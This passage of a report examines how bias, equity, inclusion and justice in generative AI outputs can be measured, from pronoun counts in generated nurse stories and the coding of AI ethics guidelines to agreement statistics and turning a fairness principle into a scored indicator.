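# Bias, justice and inclusion in generative AI outputs: can equity principles be made measurable?

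## What generative models produce, and what bias, equity and inclusion mean

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Examples include image generators and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These systems learn from material that people made, and their outputs repeat the ways people describe one another, including who is shown as a nurse or a boss and who never appears. In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff (2024) coded 179 documents on the subject and found that fairness was by far the most discussed issue. Ethics guidelines include fairness under several names, among them justice, equity, non-discrimination and inclusion. It is less clear how to check a model against these principles, partly because of how the models work.

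### The same prompt, a hundred times

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It learns these probabilities from a very large collection of writing. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the text ends. Many image generators are diffusion models. Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues explain in *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026) that training gradually adds noise to pictures and the model learns to reverse the process. It can then turn new noise into a new picture. Both kinds of system involve chance, so the same prompt (the text a user types in) can give different results.

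Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a short story about a nurse and gets one about a woman who is good at her job. If the teacher sent the same prompt 100 times and 98 of the stories were about women, no story would be objectionable on its own, but the set would be skewed. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instance harms, such as a slur, where a single output does the damage, from distributional harms, which show only in aggregate. Habitually calling doctors "he" can be a distributional harm.

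For *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) ran 100 differently worded prompts five times on each of four models, collecting 500 stories about nurses per model. The nurse was "she" in 98 percent of GPT-4's stories and in 100 percent of those from the other three models. In US Census data, 88 percent of nurses are women.

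Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, defines a model's default mathematically. For a prompt x, a model assigns a probability P(y|x) to every complete text y, and these probabilities add up to 1. Let α(y) be a score for some feature, say 1 if the nurse in story y is a woman and 0 if not. The model's default for that feature is the average Σ P(y|x)·α(y) over all possible stories. The average can't be read from a single story, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Rios-Sialer drew 201 very short love stories about a nurse from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older, small Anthropic model, and had three other models judge each one. The average score for "the nurse is a woman" was 0.726, and for "the nurse is a man" 0.017. Because the two scores leave about a quarter of the total unassigned, 0.726 is lower than the share of women among nurses with a gender, which is about 98 percent.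 Menz and colleagues found much the same share after setting aside the few stories with no usable pronoun.

A hundred runs is a modest sample. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, used 100 images for each occupation and model, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 9.8 percentage points when the true share is near half. The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of runs. So 98 women in 100 is enough to rule out the census figure of 88 percent, while 55 in 100 is compatible with an even split. Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, compared ChatGPT's occupational stories across four countries, using ten stories per profession in each. That small sample is a weakness, because the margin with ten runs is about 31 points.

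Measuring small differences also requires repeated batches. In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), researchers had 15 models write children's stories about daughters and sons, and repeated the exercise five times. In GPT-4.1's stories, words of communion (warmth, care) were more frequent for daughters in every batch. Words of agency (drive, assertion) were very slightly more frequent for daughters in some batches and for sons in the rest, so a study with only one batch could have reported a difference in either direction.

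### Loan decisions and open-ended text

Most formal measures of fairness come from classifiers, which are simpler than generative models. A classifier might take in a fixed set of facts about a loan applicant and return "approve" or "refuse". *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) distinguishes predictive systems, which classify inputs or estimate probabilities, from generative ones, which model the structure of human-made data and produce new samples like it. In the loan example, the applicants are real people who all want approval, and an auditor can check the approvals of men and women against who later repays and compare the error rates.

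*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) explains why fairness measures designed for decisions such as lending are hard to apply to language models. A loan applicant is a real person, but the people in generated stories and pictures, such as Sarah the nurse, often are not. It is unclear whether a search for "CEO" should return equal numbers of men and women or the proportions found where the user lives. A lender can delete the "gender" column from its data, but signs of group membership occur throughout ordinary text, and removing them damages the meaning. The same model may also assess CVs and draft emails, tasks that affect different groups and call for different standards. The paper concludes that no general-purpose model can be fair, in the strict sense of the formal measures, across all its uses. It still recommends testing in particular contexts, and counting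 the men and women in generated stories about nurses can be one such test.

The makers of older tools acknowledged the tools' limits. Microsoft's *Fairlearn whitepaper* (2020) describes a software toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness, and states that the toolkit can mitigate stereotyping and under-representation only indirectly. The toolkit also does not focus on justice or due process.

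### Bias needs a reference point

In statistics, bias is a systematic deviation from a reference value. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, even though nobody has done anything wrong. "Skew" is a convenient word for this sense alone. For generated stories, the reference value is hard to choose. Menz and colleagues also collected stories about doctors and surgeons. The table gives the percentage of stories in which the character was "she", beside the percentage of women in each job.

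| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 | US Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 84 | 50 | 68 | 79 | 39 |
| Surgeons | 80 | 36 | 64 | 59 | 18 |
| Nurses | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |

All four models over-represent women in all three jobs relative to the census. If the benchmark is an even split instead, GPT-3.5 matches it exactly for doctors but is as far from it as possible for nurses, because all of its nurses are women.

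In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also compare model outputs with how male or female people believe each occupation to be. They ran one story prompt 75 times for each of 106 occupations on ten models. Women made up roughly 65 to 80 percent of the characters, well above their share of the workforce. But when they ranked the occupations from most male to most female, the models' order was closer to human stereotype ratings than to labour statistics. A model can therefore over-represent women overall and still order occupations by stereotype. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.72 with the stereotype ratings and 0.62 with the labour statistics. For GPT-4o the gap was slight, at 0.57 against 0.54.

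In its moral sense, bias means unjust treatment. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. A skew alone does not meet that definition. For example, a model that gave most of its fictional plumbers names beginning with M would be skewed but would wrong nobody. Fairlearn's guide *Fairness in Machine Learning* instead defines unfairness by the harm to people, whatever the cause or intent, and avoids using the word "bias" to describe what the software does.

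### Non-discrimination, equality, equity, inclusion, justice

Guidelines often conflate these terms, though they refer to different requirements. Non-discrimination is the narrowest and the closest to law. It forbids treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, which is an identity trait specified in law. The UK's Equality Act 2010 lists age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation and several more. People who share such a trait form a protected group.

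*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. In direct discrimination, someone is treated worse because of a protected characteristic such as age, as when a chatbot advises an employer against a well-qualified applicant because she is 60. In indirect discrimination, a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The workbook's example is a job advertisement asking for native English speakers, which disadvantages applicants of other nationalities even if they are fluent. A chatbot drafting the advertisement could easily include that requirement.

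Formal equality means the same rules for everyone. A chatbot meets it if a request gets the same help whatever name it is signed with. Equity can require different treatment. Talukdar and Salmani define it as fair access together with differential support that addresses historical disadvantage. The two principles can lead to very different judgments of the same output. In GPT-4's stories, 80 percent of surgeons are women, compared with 18 percent in the census. That is a large error if the aim is to mirror the profession, but it may be a remedy, though perhaps an excessive one, if the aim is to help girls picture themselves as surgeons. Leslie and colleagues call the wider aim substantive equality, meaning attention to how opportunities and outcomes are actually distributed, and they want public bodies to pursue it alongside formal equality.

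Talukdar and Salmani define inclusion as valuing all voices and perspectives in the design and deployment of a system. Applied to outputs, inclusion more narrowly means whether members of a group appear and in what roles. In Rios-Sialer's study, none of the 201 love stories the model generated contained a same-sex couple. When the experimenter supplied an opening in which a nurse stood at the altar with "his partner", the score for same-sex couples rose to about 0.2, so the model could write such stories but left them out by default.

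Justice is the broadest of these terms. Leslie and colleagues describe social justice as a commitment to a society that is equitable, fair and able to confront the root causes of injustice. It includes material resources, the recognition of cultural difference and redress for past wrongs. These are properties of social arrangements, not of a paragraph of text. The same workbook distinguishes a system's output, which is what it generates, from the outcome, which is what then happens to people. Counting the pronouns in a story about a nurse measures an output, but it does not show whether a boy ever considers nursing, which is an outcome.

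### Three kinds of harm

One way to bridge that gap is to ask what harm an output could do. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the computing literature, found wide agreement on three categories of harm, which also apply to generative models, though imperfectly.

Allocative harm occurs when a group receives less of some good or opportunity. If an employer asks a chatbot to shortlist CVs and it passes over applicants with names common among Black Americans, those applicants get fewer interviews.

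Representational harm occurs when a system's output stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. It ranges from mild cases, such as the nurse stories, to severe ones, such as text that links Muslims to terrorism.

A quality-of-service gap exists when a system works less well for one group than for another. For example, a student who writes in African-American English might get vaguer answers than a classmate who asks the same question in standard English. The review cites speech recognition software that got about 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists the harms of such gaps: alienation, the extra work of getting the system to function, and the loss of its benefits.

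Researchers draw the lines between these categories differently. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* classifies unequal performance as a representational harm, while Rauh and colleagues treat it as a separate category. In 2022, Rauh and colleagues also classified 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers) and found that none directly measured unequal allocation. The reason still applies. Benchmarks score a model's output, but a harm such as a lost interview happens after a person acts on that output.

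### Where skew enters

Bias can start with the training data, which may leave some groups out and, even when carefully gathered, still records an unequal world. Models can then amplify the patterns they learned. Rios-Sialer reviews the evidence for mode collapse, in which a generative model over-produces the most common patterns in its data and drops the rare ones. A rise from 88 percent women among real nurses to 98 or 100 percent among fictional ones would fit this pattern. But amplification alone cannot explain the results for doctors, because women are a minority of real doctors and made up half or more of the fictional ones.

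The usual explanation is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In training from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, so the raters' tastes also shape its outputs. Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse or soften certain outputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that such steps explain the surplus of women, because 82 percent of the stories from GPT-2 XL, a model from before these steps were common, had a male protagonist. This comparison is weak evidence, since GPT-2 XL is also older and far smaller than GPT-4o, and any of these differences could matter. Tuning may also lead models to leave out gender altogether. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, describes earlier work by Gillespie in which leading Microsoft and OpenAI models often avoided giving an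 ambiguous character any gender. Gillespie guessed that the companies had intervened.

Developers can also steer a finished model with system instructions, text placed before the user's prompt that the user normally does not see. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew people of varied race and gender even when the prompt named a historical setting where nearly everyone had been a white man. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders lacked the information to say how the images came about. Nobody could tell from the images alone whether they resulted from a hidden instruction or from training.

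The last source is the user's own wording. When Menz and colleagues asked for stories about an "arrogant", "impolite" or "unempathetic" doctor or surgeon, fewer than 12 percent of these characters were women in every model. At least 92 percent of nurses were women, whatever trait or rank the prompt mentioned. In GPT-3.5's outputs about nurses, Menz and colleagues found 100 percent women, while an earlier study they cite had found 58 percent. They point out that the earlier study used less varied prompts. Even words that seem neutral can matter. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men more than 90 percent of the time for "a human being", but 72.5 percent of its figures for "someone" looked female. A Google model given the same prompts mostly drew women.

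Pronouns are easy to count, and anyone can repeat the count, but the count alone doesn't show whether a model's outputs are just. To judge that, someone has to say what share of each pronoun would be right and why, and show that the wrong share harms somebody. The judgment would also have to hold if a different adjective were used.

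## What AI ethics guidelines say about justice, and why the word is hard to code

Deciding what share of fictional nurses should be women requires a standard, and ethics guidelines are an obvious place to look for one. Governments, companies, professional bodies and universities have published hundreds of them, most after 2016. Researchers code these guidelines by labelling passages with themes such as privacy or justice, then counting the documents in which each theme occurs. The counts for justice are high but hard to compare across studies, because each team decided for itself which words and ideas belong to justice.

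### Sixteen ideas under one heading

The best-known survey, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, found justice and fairness in 68 of 84 AI ethics documents, or 81 percent. Only transparency was more common, appearing in 73, and no principle appeared in all 84.

Their heading "justice & fairness" pools sixteen ideas. Five are general terms: fairness, justice, equality, equity and consistency. Two, bias and discrimination, are things to avoid. Diversity, inclusion, plurality and accessibility concern the range of people a system serves. Another four concern what someone can do about a bad decision: challenge it, have it reversed, or obtain redress or a remedy. The last is access and distribution. Some of these ideas have little to do with each other. The 68 include both a company that promises to check its training data for bias and a trade union that wants the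 profits of automation shared out. The company could check all of its chatbot's training data without doing anything to meet the union's demand.

Issuers also differ in which of these ideas they choose. Jobin and colleagues found that private companies refer to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. That may be because the word "discrimination" has legal consequences, though this is only a guess. Public bodies put more weight on AI's effects on the labour market. As remedies, data protection offices prefer testing, monitoring and auditing, while other issuers want technical standards, more public information, a right to appeal, or a more diverse workforce. An auditor could look for bias in a model's outputs, but could not tell from them whether an organisation offers a right to appeal.

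Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, coded 40 guidelines from public bodies, expert groups and companies. Non-discrimination and fairness, which they treated as one principle, appeared in 82.5 percent. They report that private issuers favour principles the law already covers, such as non-discrimination, which seems to contradict the earlier survey. But a company that wrote only "our AI is fair" would count under the joint code, so that code can't show whether companies avoid the word "discrimination". Rudschies and colleagues also coded contestability (the chance to challenge a decision) and accessibility separately, and found that companies mention both considerably less than public bodies and experts do. The survey of 84 documents puts both ideas under justice, so a company that mentions bias is counted there even if it mentions neither.

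*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), the largest hand-coded survey of this kind, reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries. It treats "Justice/Equity/Fairness/Non-discrimination" and "Diversity/Inclusion/Pluralism/Accessibility" as separate but closely tied categories. A guideline that asks only for inclusion would therefore count towards justice in the 2019 survey but not in this one. Of the documents from non-governmental and civil society organisations, 88.2 percent called for fairness. Corrêa and colleagues also describe a review by Fjeld and colleagues in which fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 of the prominent documents it covered.

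The percentages are lower when ideas are coded more narrowly. A review of diversity, equity and inclusion in 46 guidelines found equity or fairness in 76 percent and non-discrimination in 57 percent. Only 13 percent recommended formal remedies for people whom an AI system had discriminated against. The 2019 survey counted remedy together with fifteen other ideas, so its high total partly obscures how rare remedy is.

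Figures can also change when one survey cites another. Corrêa and colleagues report that 77 percent of the guidelines in Hagendorff's early review of about twenty mentioned justice, while Rudschies and colleagues, citing the same review, report at least 90 percent for fairness. The two groups may have used different versions of the review.

Two guidelines can use the same word for different requirements. Corrêa and colleagues compare an Internet Society paper, which links fairness to economic opportunities for all, with a set of principles from New Zealand, which defines it as AI systems not unjustly harming people. A chatbot available only to wealthy customers that treats all of them politely would fail the first definition and might pass the second. Most documents also mention discrimination without defining it, but the Toronto Declaration, by Amnesty International and Access Now, explains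 at length what the term means in international law.

### Guidelines written for chatbots and image generators

Newer guidelines deal with generative AI in particular workplaces, and researchers have asked narrower questions about them. Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), in *Policies in Parallel?*, examined AI policies from 52 news organisations in twelve countries. Of the 33 dated policies, 29 came out in 2023 in the months after ChatGPT's release. Only 19 of the 52 (37 percent) referred to algorithmic bias, while 28 dealt with data privacy. These figures don't show that newsrooms care half as much about justice as the issuers of 2019 did, because algorithmic bias corresponds to only one of the sixteen ideas.

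A small sample shows how grouping changes the count. Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025), in *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, coded the generative AI policies of ten European universities. Five warned about bias in AI output, and four warned about digital inequity, or unequal access to the tools, as when some students pay for a better version. Only KU Leuven did both. The theme would therefore appear at one university if a code required both warnings, and at eight if it accepted either. Another of the paper's codes, "no prioritisation", is defined as ensuring that AI tools do not unfairly favour certain content or viewpoints. If that counts as fairness too, the total rises to all ten. But elsewhere the paper describes the same warning as being about answers that fail to prioritise arguments, which is a complaint about quality.

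Other researchers group bias with matters unrelated to justice. *Silent on Code?* (2026) covers generative AI guidance at Canadian polytechnics and research universities, and its codebook has a single entry for "accuracy/bias". All 13 polytechnics and 13 of the 15 universities had guidance under this entry. A document could qualify by warning that chatbots invent references, without ever mentioning stereotypes. Equitable access had a separate entry, which included eight institutions from each group.

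The label "equity" is used no more consistently. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), an analysis of 36 documents about AI in American schools, uses it for equal access to the technology and has a separate question about algorithmic bias. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025), which analyses university policies, uses it for whether AI output discriminates against social groups. The second study's "bias" code is looser, since a policy meets it by mentioning that output may be biased, even without defining the term. Comparing the two studies' results for equity would therefore mean comparing access to AI with discrimination in its output.

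Programmers now also write guidelines in the form of instruction files for coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 such files and found statements related to ethics in 39.4 percent. In a closer reading of 702 samples, fairness mainly meant accessibility, such as making a program usable for disabled people, and localisation, which adapts it to other languages and regions. None had an instruction about discrimination. This shows how much the meaning of fairness depends on who is writing, though the omission isn't necessarily neglect, since much software makes no decisions about people.

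### Searching for words

Reading hundreds of documents takes a long time, so some teams begin with keyword coding, in which software labels every passage that contains a chosen word. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Navigating the Ethical Landscape of AI in Healthcare*, used MAXQDA to code government documents and academic articles. Their search for "race" also returned "embrace" and "trace", because the program matched strings of letters rather than whole words, so they had to check the results by hand.

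Searching for "race" as a whole word would exclude "embrace" but keep "the AI race" and "a race to the bottom", which are common phrases in writing about AI policy. Words with several senses are a harder problem. Wu and Liu give the example of "language", which led them to passages on both the diversity of human languages and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.

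The main words for justice have the same problem. In a neural network, a bias is a number that the software adds to a neuron's weighted inputs. Equity can mean shares in a company. "Ministry of Justice" may appear only as part of an address. "Discriminative model" is a standard name for a model that learns to tell classes apart, such as the loan classifier described earlier, so a search for "discriminat" would find it in a technical manual with no mention of people.

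A keyword search also misses passages about justice that contain none of the keywords. The ten passages below are invented. The search looks for the strings "bias", "fair", "justice", "equity" and "discriminat".

| Passage | Keyword found? | About justice? |
|---|---|---|
| The system must not discriminate by race or sex. | yes | yes |
| Test training data for bias against minorities. | yes | yes |
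| AI should promote equity between rich and poor regions. | yes | yes |
| Decisions about benefits must be fair. | yes | yes |
| Each neuron adds a bias to its inputs. | yes | no |
| The fund will take equity in AI start-ups. | yes | no |
| Send comments to the Ministry of Justice. | yes | no |
| The tool should understand regional accents as well as standard speech. | no | yes |
| Anyone refused a loan by software may appeal to a person. | no | yes |
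| Do not type passwords into a chatbot. | no | no |

Precision is the share of the search's hits that are correct. The search finds seven passages, and four of them are about justice, so precision is 4/7, or 57 percent. Recall is the share of the relevant passages that the search finds. It finds four of the six passages about justice, so recall is 4/6, or 67 percent. Adding "appeal" to the list would raise recall to 5/6, but in a longer text it would also match irrelevant phrases such as "an appealing design".

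The search returns seven passages and the true number is six, so someone who looked only at the totals would think it had worked well. But it got half of the ten passages wrong, with three false hits and two misses. These errors happened to mostly offset each other, and there's no reason to expect that in a different set of documents.

Longer documents are also more likely to produce false matches. Most surveys count a document if the theme occurs anywhere in it, so one false match is enough. Suppose each page has a 2 percent chance of containing one. A 20-page document then has about a 33 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). The newsroom policies that Becker and colleagues collected ranged from 87 to 3,972 words, and a longer policy is more likely to mention any given theme, whether by accident or on purpose.

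### Where a word belongs

Even when a keyword search has no errors, researchers must still decide which theme each word belongs to. For *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues collected 436 documents and defined several themes by keywords. They put "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias" under fairness, but "discrimination" under regulation, along with "law", "harm" and "gdpr" (the European Union's data protection law). A guideline that said only "AI must not discriminate" would therefore count towards regulation and not fairness, although most people would call it a demand for fairness.

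The table of how often themes occur together pairs each theme with itself on the diagonal, so the diagonal gives the share of documents in each theme. That share is 0.48 for fairness and 0.51 for regulation, or about 209 and 222 of the 436 documents. The share in both themes is 0.37.

The share of guidelines found to address fairness depends on how they are searched. Besides the 48 percent, Gornet and colleagues report two other results for the same 436 documents. The words "fair" or "fairness" occur in 72 percent of them, while filtering with the justice keywords from Jobin and colleagues leaves 78 documents, or 18 percent. The difference between 48 percent and the 81 percent in the 2019 survey is therefore not enough to conclude that fairness has become less popular.

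The lowest figure is strange because the search with the older list, which includes "fairness" and "bias", found fewer than half as many documents as the search with the newer, shorter list. If a single match were enough in both searches, the older list would have produced at least as many results, so the two searches can't have used the same matching rule. The older list was also never designed for software. Its entries were labels that people applied after reading a passage, and Gornet and colleagues point out that readers could decide case by case whether a generic word fitted the theme. A computer searching for "challenge" or "access" can't make that judgement and will find "the challenges of AI" and "access to the server".

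### Translation

Most of this research depends on English. Gornet and colleagues included only English documents and excluded unofficial translations, because a translator's word choices can add ideas that aren't in the original. Their example is a term usually translated as "harmony", whose moral overtones in English may reflect the translator more than the writer. They call the term Chinese, although the document they cite came from an advisory board in Japan.

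Translation makes justice harder to code. The French *équité* can become "equity" or "fairness" in English, and the German *Gerechtigkeit* can become "justice" or "fairness", so two translators could produce versions of one guideline that fall under different keywords. Becker and colleagues translated 31 of their 52 newsroom policies with the program DeepL and checked the results where they could. These translations are probably good enough to establish whether a policy mentions bias, but they are a weak basis for distinguishing equality from equity.

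Leaving out other languages also causes surveys to underrepresent some regions. Corrêa and colleagues searched in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, but documents from South America, Africa and Oceania still made up less than 4.5 percent of their sample. They argue that people in these places do debate AI ethics, but often without publishing guidelines. The survey of 84 documents included none from African or South American countries, except those issued by international organisations. Groups that matter elsewhere, such as castes in India, may therefore be largely missing from the resulting idea of who needs protection.

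### Mentioning a principle and committing to it

"AI systems sometimes discriminate" and "we will test our system for discrimination every month" both count as mentions of equity, though only the second proposes a practice. Wu and Liu tried to separate proposals from descriptions by treating a coded passage as a proposal if it contained one of eight modal verbs (shall, should, can, could, will, would, may or might). By this test, 48.56 percent of passages on inclusiveness and equity were proposals, the lowest share among their six principles, compared with 66.67 percent for human safety and public interest. They conclude that writers on equity in healthcare describe problems more than they call for standards.

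The 48.56 percent is the share of passages that contain at least one of eight modal verbs, so it is only a rough measure of how many passages make proposals. It includes statements such as "AI can reproduce bias," which proposes nothing, and misses instructions such as "Test every model for bias." The list of verbs also leaves out "must," the verb a strict rule is most likely to use. The true share of proposals could therefore be higher or lower.

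A person who reads the passages can distinguish warnings from rules, as Kaffee and colleagues did when they coded the policies of ten European news organisations. Several policies mention bias, but only those of the Guardian and the publisher Mediahuis propose concrete measures. Even these measures are loose. The Guardian wants to "guard against the danger of bias" in models and training data, and Mediahuis asks staff to watch out for biases and work to address them. An editor trying to comply would still have to decide which test to run and what result would be bad enough to act on.

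### When two people read the same passage

Human coders understand context, but they don't always agree. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders each read 100 passages and label 50 of them "justice". They both apply the label to the same 40 passages and both leave it off another 40, so observed agreement is 80 percent. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would be expected to agree on 50 percent of the passages, 25 with the label and 25 without. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance.

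Whether 0.6 is good enough is a matter of convention. Becker and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Its inventor recommends a value of at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Becker and colleagues averaged 0.94, with two coders disagreeing on 68 of the 1,820 judgements they each made. Many of the questions were simple, such as whether a policy mentions algorithmic bias, so the high score is weak evidence of how well the same people would agree on whether a policy is just.

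Kappa can be misleading when nearly every document has the same label, as often happens with fairness. If two coders each find fairness in 90 of 100 guidelines, and agree on 85 that have it and 5 that don't, their agreement is 90 percent. But with labels this unbalanced, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. AC1, a measure less sensitive to the imbalance, is 0.88. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a similar gap in real data, where three language models labelled the reasons readers gave for preferring one literary text over another. For one label, kappa was 0.62 and AC1 was 0.90.

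Gornet and colleagues report a kappa of 0.712, using a version for more than two coders, but this measures agreement on which documents to include in the collection, not on what fairness is. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, ten people read the documents, then one team member reviewed all 200 and the team discussed uncertain cases. This makes the labels more consistent, but it can't show whether a second reviewer would have chosen the same ones. In the review of 46 guidelines, two graduate students reached a kappa of 0.85 on the principles. Both were studying AI, and people with similar training can agree closely while missing the same things.

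### Mistake or difference of opinion

A low kappa is sometimes a sign of bad work. A coder may skip a paragraph, which rereading can fix, or the instructions may be unclear about whether affordable access counts as equity, which calls for a better codebook. Becker and colleagues tested their codebook on small samples twice, revised it each time, and settled the remaining differences by discussion.

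Other disagreements persist because the coders see the matter differently. *Agree to Disagree?* examines how people and language models label what its abstract calls constructs of marginalization, such as discrimination and hate speech. *Paying Attention to Marginalised Groups in Human and Computational Content Coding* (Snurb, 2024) summarises a talk on the subject by the researcher Ahrabhi Kathirgamalingam. Coders labelled racism in German news texts and answered questions about their own experiences of racism, and those experiences affected their labels. Kathirgamalingam argued that measures of agreement assume a single correct answer, which may not exist for such concepts.

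Two people coding a text for justice can disagree without either misreading it. One may regard a hiring quota as fair and the other may regard it as discrimination. Telling them to discuss it until they agree may just mean that the more confident or senior person wins. A majority vote also removes the minority's view from the data, which can be serious when the minority are the people the principle is supposed to protect.

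Not every disagreement is worth keeping. If coders still disagree after a term is clearly defined, and their labels differ by background, researchers can publish each group's labels separately. If the disagreement disappears once the codebook excludes company shares from the definition of "equity", it was a mistake.

### Language models as coders

Language models can now do much of the reading. For *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, two researchers answered 30 questions about each of the 36 documents, and Claude answered the same questions independently. Claude matched the researchers' agreed final answers in 935 of 1,080 cases, or 86.6 percent, which makes it useful for a first pass. However, the figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and it covers all the questions together, so the rate for algorithmic bias alone could be different.

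How often a model agrees with human annotators also depends on who the annotators are. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) sets out a way to test this. Three models label each text under three prompts, and the researchers compare the nine labels with those of human annotators whose gender, race and education they know. An overall accuracy score would not show whether a model agreed more often with one group.

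Kathirgamalingam's results suggest that the choice of model matters too. According to Snurb, GPT-3.5 labelled more of the news texts as racist than GPT-4o did, and both models' labels changed substantially when they were told to answer as a person who had or had not experienced racism. GPT-4o's labels were closer to the human coders' on average but differed systematically for reports about crime and migration. Both models are old now, and newer ones may not make the same errors. The dependence on instructions is harder to remove, because someone still has to tell the model what to look for.

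*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) shows how hard justice is to code. It used a language model to sort university courses by whether they focus on equality, equity or justice. The prompt explains equality and equity with examples of statistical fairness measures, but explains justice as "concepts that allow for justice". The model will still return a count, but that count depends on whatever meaning of justice the model applies.

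### How much a count can support

A high count is good evidence that organisations of many kinds feel they ought to mention fairness. Rudschies and colleagues compared several surveys and found that justice and fairness was the only principle that all of them treated as central. Counts can also reveal omissions, such as how relatively little the companies say about challenging a decision. Researchers who keep the same codebook can track how the vocabulary changes over time.

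How often guidelines name a principle is a poor guide to its importance, because the count depends on who is in the sample. In the same 40 guidelines, 10 of 14 public bodies and 9 of 14 expert groups named freedom as a principle, but none of the 12 companies did. That is 19 of 40, or 47.5 percent, so a rule that kept only majority principles would drop freedom. Without the companies, the share would be 68 percent and the rule would keep it, even though nobody's reasons for valuing freedom had changed.

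Such counts are even less useful for judging what happens after guidelines are published. Only 4 of the 52 newsroom policies mention any mechanism for enforcing them. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools, such as self-assessment questionnaires or software for reducing bias, in just 2 percent of their 200 documents. Someone who wanted to hold a chatbot to the 68 guidelines of 2019 would have to choose one of the sixteen ideas and then work out which answers would violate it, since most of these documents leave both steps to the reader.

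## How a principle is turned into an indicator and a score

To hold a chatbot to a principle such as fairness, someone has to decide what the principle means in a particular use and which observations would show a breach. Social scientists have a similar problem when they measure democracy or intelligence, which, like fairness, cannot be observed directly. They call such qualities constructs. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) describes four steps from a construct to a score: contextualise, systematise, operationalise and apply. The steps draw on work by the political scientists Adcock and Collier, which Chouldechova and colleagues (2024) and Wallach and colleagues (2025) adapted to generative AI.

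### One principle in four steps

The principle "outputs should not disadvantage women" could apply, for example, to a chatbot that turns managers' notes about each employee into an annual review. The company's directors read the reviews when they decide on pay rises.

Contextualising means identifying the broad concern and the setting in which it arises. Here the concern is that women might lose pay because of the chatbot. "Disadvantage" is still vague, since it could mean weaker reviews, stereotyped reviews, or a tool that works less well for female managers.

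Systematising a construct means defining it explicitly and splitting it into measurable parts. Truong and colleagues propose three parts for unfairness: the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should not affect who gets it, and the morally decisive factors that can justify a difference. In the example, the benefit is support for a pay rise, sex is arbitrary, and the quality of the work described in the notes is decisive. The company could then define fairness to mean that reviews based on the same notes support a pay rise equally strongly for women and men. This is one application of the principle of fair equality of chances, under which people with equal claims have equal prospects whatever their group.

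Operationalising a principle means fixing a procedure for labelling and scoring. Suppose the company writes 200 sets of notes and submits each set twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. Staff then rate each review from 1 to 5 for how strongly it supports a pay rise, with names and pronouns blanked out. The indicator is the men's average rating minus the women's, and the company sets a threshold of 0.1 points.

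Applying the indicator means running the procedure to obtain a score. Suppose the men's reviews average 4.1 and the women's 3.9, a gap of 0.2. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is 1.96 × 1/√200, or about 0.14, so the true gap is probably between 0.06 and 0.34. This is good evidence that the chatbot writes weaker reviews for women, but it doesn't show whether the gap exceeds the threshold.

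A different choice at any step could have changed the result. If the company had defined disadvantage as stereotyping, the raters would have checked whether the reviews praised women as "supportive" and men as "strategic", and the same reviews might have passed. Also, if real managers write vaguer notes about women, the chatbot's reviews of women will be vaguer too, but a test that uses identical notes can't detect this.

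Truong and colleagues argue that researchers often neglect systematisation and go straight from a broad concern to a metric. They consider systematisation harder for generative AI than for a loan classifier, partly because two people can judge the same output differently.

### Validity and reliability

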